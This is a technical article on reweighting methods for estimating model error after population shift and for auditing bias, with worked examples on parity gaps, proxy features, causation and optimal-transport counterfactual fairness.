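A lender may have to wait years to learn which new borrowers repay, but it wants to know now whether its model still works. In *Entropic Projection Alignment*, Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026) at J.P. Morgan reweight old cases with known outcomes until they resemble the new cases, then use the weighted error rate to estimate the model's error on the new population. The weights have the same exponential form as in Bachoc and colleagues' method, but the targets come from the new data rather than from an analyst's "what if" question. Across several kinds of population change, their error estimates were 30–70% better than those of competing methods, and the computation was about ten times faster.

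Amoukou and colleagues match more than the means. In one of their examples, a population split evenly between the values −2 and 2 has the same mean as one split evenly between −1 and 1, but a model that works well on one may fail on the other. In principle, the analyst must match every property that affects how much two candidate models disagree. For linear models with squared error, these properties are the averages of all the features, their squares and their products. For decision trees, the analyst would have to match the share of cases in every region that a tree could create, and there are far too many such regions. Amoukou and colleagues therefore divide each feature, and the model's prediction, into ten bins and match the share of cases in each bin.

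This limits what an ordinary error curve can forecast. The accuracy of 86.6% at a mean age of 45 applies to the population that the weights produce. The model's accuracy could differ in a real town with the same mean age but more students and pensioners. An analyst with data from that town should match its age distribution, and preferably its other features too.

Amoukou and colleagues also use the weights to find out which features changed. They reweight the data to match the new data on different subsets of features, estimate the distance between each reweighted data set and the new one, and choose the smallest subset whose distance is within 5% of the minimum. They then use the reweighted cases to adapt the model to the new population.

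All of this requires that some model could predict well in both populations. If a recession makes every kind of borrower less likely to repay, the old outcomes don't reflect that change, so reweighting them won't reveal the higher error.

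## Testing a model for bias

An auditor may want to know whether a model treats men and women differently. Sex is a protected attribute, a characteristic such as ethnic origin on which decisions should not depend. XAI-ANITI's *Ethik AI* gives detecting the influence of such attributes as the first use of the software, and defines fairness as making sure that a decision was not based on them. Reweighting cannot settle that question alone, but it can narrow it down in four steps:

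1. Stress the protected attribute and see how the share of favourable predictions changes.
2. Split the test set by group, apply the same stress to another feature in each group, and compare the curves.
3. Repeat the comparison for error rates, if the test set includes true outcomes.
4. Look for features that may stand in for the attribute.

### Changing the mix of groups

Suppose that 67% of the people in a test set are men, and that a model makes a favourable prediction for 30% of the men and 10% of the women. To lower the share of men to 50%, the analyst counts each man 0.75 times and each woman 1.52 times. All men have the same weight, so the favourable rate among men stays at 30%. For the same reason, the rate among women stays at 10%. If s is the new share of men, the overall share of favourable predictions is

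0.30s + 0.10(1 − s) = 0.10 + 0.20s.

This gives 23.4% for the original population and 20% for equal numbers of men and women. The graph is a straight line, and its slope of 0.20 is the parity gap, the difference between the two groups' favourable rates. Auditors also use the ratio of the rates, called disparate impact, which is one third here. Loubes, Rottembourg and Sourial (2025) note in *Audit de biais algorithmiques* that people commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a significant bias.

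For an attribute with two values, the first step therefore adds nothing to the standard measures, which need only two averages. With several ethnic groups, varying one group's share also gives a straight line, whose slope is the gap between that group and everyone else combined. Only an attribute with many values on a scale, such as age, can give a line that isn't straight.

### Comparing groups at the same level of another feature

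Two models with the same parity gap can work very differently. In this invented example, half the men and a tenth of the women have a degree:

| Approval rate | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, with a degree | 55% | 55% |
| Model A, without a degree | 5% | 5% |
| Model B, with a degree | 55% | 10% |
| Model B, without a degree | 5% | 10% |

Both models approve 30% of the men and 10% of the women. The analyst reweights the women until half of them have a degree, so that each graduate counts 5 times and each non-graduate 0.56 times. Model A then approves 30% of the women, which closes the gap, while model B still approves 10%. The difference in education therefore accounts for the whole gap in model A and none of it in model B. The drawback is that reweighting reduces the effective sample size for women to 36% of their actual number.

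When the feature has many values, such as years of education, the analyst should aim for the same mean in both groups rather than the same stress level τ. Each group has its own mean and quantiles, so τ = 0.5 can correspond to 12 years of education among men and 11 among women. Groups with equal means can still have different distributions, so matching the share of people in each of several bands, as Amoukou and colleagues do for new populations, gives a stricter comparison.

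Even if the gap disappears, the model is not necessarily fair. *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector* (Chhun, Fliche and Uri, 2026), a discussion paper from France's financial supervisor, describes algorithmic fairness as preventing *unjustified* inequalities, including those only indirectly linked to a sensitive attribute. It also accepts that financial firms have to distinguish between customers by risk. Model A's use of degrees might be justified if graduates repay more reliably, and hard to defend otherwise. Reweighting can identify education as the feature in question, but it can't show whether using it is justified.

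### Comparing errors

Wrongly rejecting a reliable applicant harms that applicant, while the lender bears most of the harm from accepting an unreliable one. The most relevant figure for fairness to applicants is therefore each group's true positive rate, the share of its reliable applicants whom the model accepts. The analyst can compute this rate separately for men and women and see how each rate changes as, say, average income rises.

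Overall accuracy is a poor substitute, because always predicting a low income is more accurate for the group with fewer high earners. If 30% of men and 10% of women have high incomes, that rule is 70% accurate for men and 90% accurate for women. A model with an accuracy of 85% for men and 91% for women therefore improves on the rule by 15 percentage points for men and only one for women.

The true outcomes can also mislead. A bank only learns whether people repay if it lends to them, so its records contain no outcomes for reliable applicants it turned down. If the bank wrongly rejected more women than men in the past, the true positive rates won't show it.

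### Men's and women's faces

CelebA is a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities with 40 yes-or-no labels, such as Smiling, Young and Attractive. Bachoc and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image recognition network, on it to predict Attractive. On the test photographs, the network's prediction matched the label for 86% of women and 78% of men. On the training photographs, the figures were 95% and 92%.

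They then stressed the intensity of each pixel, as they had for handwritten digits, and drew one map for women and one for men. The computation took about three minutes. Hair mattered more for predictions about men, and the contour of the face, particularly the cheeks, mattered more for predictions about women.

Neither result shows that the network is unfair. The accuracy gap of 8 percentage points deserves investigation, but Bachoc and colleagues do not report how many men and women have the label, so readers cannot compare the network with a trivial rule for each sex. The people who labelled the photographs may also have agreed less about men. The maps cover all the photographs, including those used for training, so, like the digit maps, they may describe the labels as much as the network. Giving more weight to men's hair also doesn't in itself put men or women at a disadvantage. Bachoc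 and colleagues present the maps as evidence of the network's flexibility, not as a test for bias.

A more direct test would use the labels as features. An analyst could raise the share of people labelled Young to the same level among men and women, and then compare predictions and errors. For photographs without such labels, software would first have to extract the features. Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, point out that statistical tests for bias must then account for the quality of the extraction.

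### Features that stand in for the attribute

Removing sex from a model's inputs does not remove features that carry information about it. In a study of unpaid telephone bills, Loubes and colleagues warn that the number of phone lines is correlated with having a large family, and that contract length is correlated with age.

The first features to check are those that differ between the groups and also affect the predictions. The analyst can find the differences by reweighting the data to change the share of men. The average of every other feature then changes linearly with that share, with a slope equal to the difference between the groups' averages. To check the effect on predictions, the analyst stresses the feature within each group. If its curve slopes in the whole population but is flat among both men and women, the feature probably seemed important only because it varies with sex. If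 the curve also slopes within each group, the model may be using the feature or something else that varies with it.

The simulation that Bachoc and colleagues used to time Shapley values illustrates this last difficulty. Its three features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The first two have a correlation of 0.5, and the third is independent of both. The coefficients are 1, 0 and −1, so the second feature has no effect on the outcome. The formula is so steep that the outcome is nearly always 1 when the first feature exceeds the third, and 0 otherwise.

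Stressing the second feature nevertheless raises the share of ones, because it gives more weight to cases where the first feature is also high. The set-up implies that at a stress level of 1, the mean of the second feature rises by 1.64 and the mean of the first by 0.82, which raises the share of ones from 50% to about 72%.

Bachoc and colleagues then repeated the stress under two more constraints, which kept the first feature's mean the same and set its covariance with the second feature to zero. The second feature's curve became flat. The first feature remained influential when they stressed it under the corresponding constraints.

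The Shapley values of the three features are about 0.45, 0.06 and 0.49. The second feature's score is small but positive, and the score alone isn't enough to tell whether the feature has a small effect or is merely correlated with another feature that matters. In the simulation, the two curves distinguish these cases.

### Correlation and causation

Bachoc and colleagues conclude from this experiment that their method can separate correlation from causation for any machine learning model. They know of no other method that can do so without looking inside the model. Loubes and Risser are more cautious in their 2022 slides, where they describe stressing each feature as a step "towards causality".

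The simulation works because the features are normally distributed. Imposing the new constraints multiplies the original distribution by the exponential of a·x₁ + b·x₂ + c·x₁x₂, for some numbers a, b and c. A normal density is the exponential of a quadratic, so the result is also normal. Jointly normal features with zero covariance are independent. As a side effect, the reweighting lowers the variance of both features from 1 to 0.75.

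With other distributions, two features can have zero covariance and still depend on each other. Suppose that a model classes drivers as high-risk from their age alone:

| Age | Past accidents | High-risk prediction | Weight after the stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 1 | 1.73 |
| 30 | 1 | 0 | 0.57 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 1 | 0 | 0.57 |
| 60 | 4 | 1 | 1.73 |

The covariance between age and accidents is zero from the start. In the last column, the average number of accidents rises from 2 to 3, while the mean age stays at 40 and the covariance stays at zero. The share of high-risk predictions rises from 40% to 69%, so accidents influence the model by Bachoc and colleagues' criterion, even though the model doesn't use them.

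For a two-valued attribute such as sex, zero covariance with education means only that men and women have the same average education. The constraint therefore achieves no more than comparing the groups at equal means, and it has the same weakness. But if education is also two-valued, as in the example with degrees, zero covariance guarantees independence.

The analyst also has to know which feature is the common cause and have data on it. In the simulation, Bachoc and colleagues knew that the first feature was the common cause. An auditor can't set a covariance with one of the model's inputs to zero if the log leaves that input out. Choosing the wrong feature can also hide a real effect. If education raises income mainly by giving people access to better occupations, removing the link between education and occupation makes education look unimportant.

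Removing the correlation between a protected attribute and a good stand-in for it also shrinks the effective sample size, because the two are strongly correlated. For two normally distributed features with correlation ρ, setting the covariance to zero multiplies the effective sample size by 1 − ρ². With 2,000 cases, it falls to 1,500 when ρ is 0.5 and to 380 when ρ is 0.9, before the analyst moves any mean.

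An auditor who can run the model can use a partial dependence plot, which is a simpler test of whether the model uses a feature directly. In the simulation, the plot would be flat for the second feature if the model had learned the true formula, so the claim that no other method makes this distinction is too strong. The objection to artificial cases still applies, but reweighting is mainly useful here to people who have no access to the model.

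### Pairing men with women

Changing only the sex in a person's record doesn't show how the model would have treated that person if they had been the other sex, because other features might have been different too. In *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2024), De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues, including Loubes and Risser, estimate those other changes with optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with the least total movement.

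If the features x of men follow a distribution P and those of women a distribution Q, the method looks for a function T that turns P into Q and minimises the average of

‖x − T(x)‖²,

the squared distance between each man's features and those of his counterpart. With height as the only feature, a man taller than 90% of men gets a counterpart taller than 90% of women. In data on 247 men and 260 women, a man who is 190 cm tall and weighs 80 kg gets a counterpart who is 177 cm tall and weighs 59 kg.

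A model passes the fairness test if it gives each person and their counterpart the same prediction. This is stricter than requiring a parity gap of zero. A model that selects the shortest 30% of men and the tallest 30% of women has no parity gap, but it gives different predictions to the tallest man and his counterpart, the tallest woman. Reweighting can't be used for this test because it doesn't match people with counterparts.

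In practice, the computation matches the men and women in the data, sometimes dividing a person between several counterparts. An auditor who has only a log of the model's past predictions could therefore compare those. Exact matching takes a lot of computing power for large data sets, and each pair of groups needs a separate matching.

De Lara and colleagues prove that these counterparts agree with those from a causal model under four conditions. None of the features may influence the protected attribute, no hidden cause may affect both, and each person's features must determine the unobserved factors behind them. The causal change must also be the gradient of a convex function. Linear models in which the attribute shifts every person's features by the same amount satisfy this condition, but some simple non-linear models don't. No one can confirm from data alone that there is no hidden common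 cause.

They compared the two approaches on US law school records, using students' entrance exam scores and earlier grades. A linear causal model moved every Black student's results by the same amount to obtain a white counterpart, and some of the resulting grade averages exceeded the maximum of 4.0. Optimal transport kept the counterparts close to the actual distribution of white students, and the two approaches gave similar answers where the data were dense. But realistic counterparts are not necessarily causally correct. *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic, 2024) combines transport with a causal graph, which again requires knowing which variables influence which.

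### What an auditor can conclude

A parity gap means that favourable predictions are more common in one group. If the gap persists after the auditor has matched the groups' distributions of the relevant features, including their combinations, those features can't explain it. The model may be using group membership itself or something the auditor hasn't matched. If the gap disappears, the auditor still has to judge whether the model's use of those features is justified.

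Finding no gap doesn't show that a model is unbiased either. Loubes and colleagues studied 900,000 unpaid telephone accounts from early 2023 and compared six models that predict whether a customer will pay within 20 days. On 300,000 test cases, the best model's ratio between the sexes was 0.98, almost perfect. But a search through different kinds of customer found one, making up nearly 3% of the cases, where the ratio was only 0.4 (confidence interval 0.15 to 0.65) and men were at a disadvantage. A group this small would barely affect a single curve for the whole population.

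The search examined 1,000 randomly placed regions in each of seven rounds, so some would look biased by chance. Loubes and colleagues advise auditors to check for this, and the safest way is to measure the ratio again in the same region with fresh data. They also recommend changing the customer's recorded sex and rerunning the model, but warn that this can miss bias that comes through features linked to sex. Finally, they suggest comparing the model with the manual rules it replaces, which may have been very biased.

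The choice of fairness measure also matters, because different criteria led Loubes and colleagues to different regions. Lafargue and colleagues describe auditing as checking that an organisation has properly implemented a given policy. An auditor should therefore choose the policy and the matching criterion before seeing the results. Loubes has been involved in French and European work on AI standards since 2024.

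Fairness measures also depend on the test set. Model A has a parity gap of 20 percentage points in the original population and no gap when half the women have degrees, even though the model is the same. In their slides, Loubes and colleagues ask whether an audit measures bias in the data or in the algorithm. They recommend reporting how a bias measure varies under stress tests of the data, including its worst value among populations close to the test set. This is probably the best use of entropic variable projection in an audit.

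Loubes and colleagues also measured different amounts of bias in different subsamples of the same test set, and they conclude that subsampling can't certify a model. With 6,400 people and the favourable rates from the first example, the 95% margin of error for the parity gap is about 2 percentage points, but in a random 3% subsample it is about 11. The researchers found that someone can make a model satisfy a fairness measure by altering the test sample, so auditors must control where the sample comes from.
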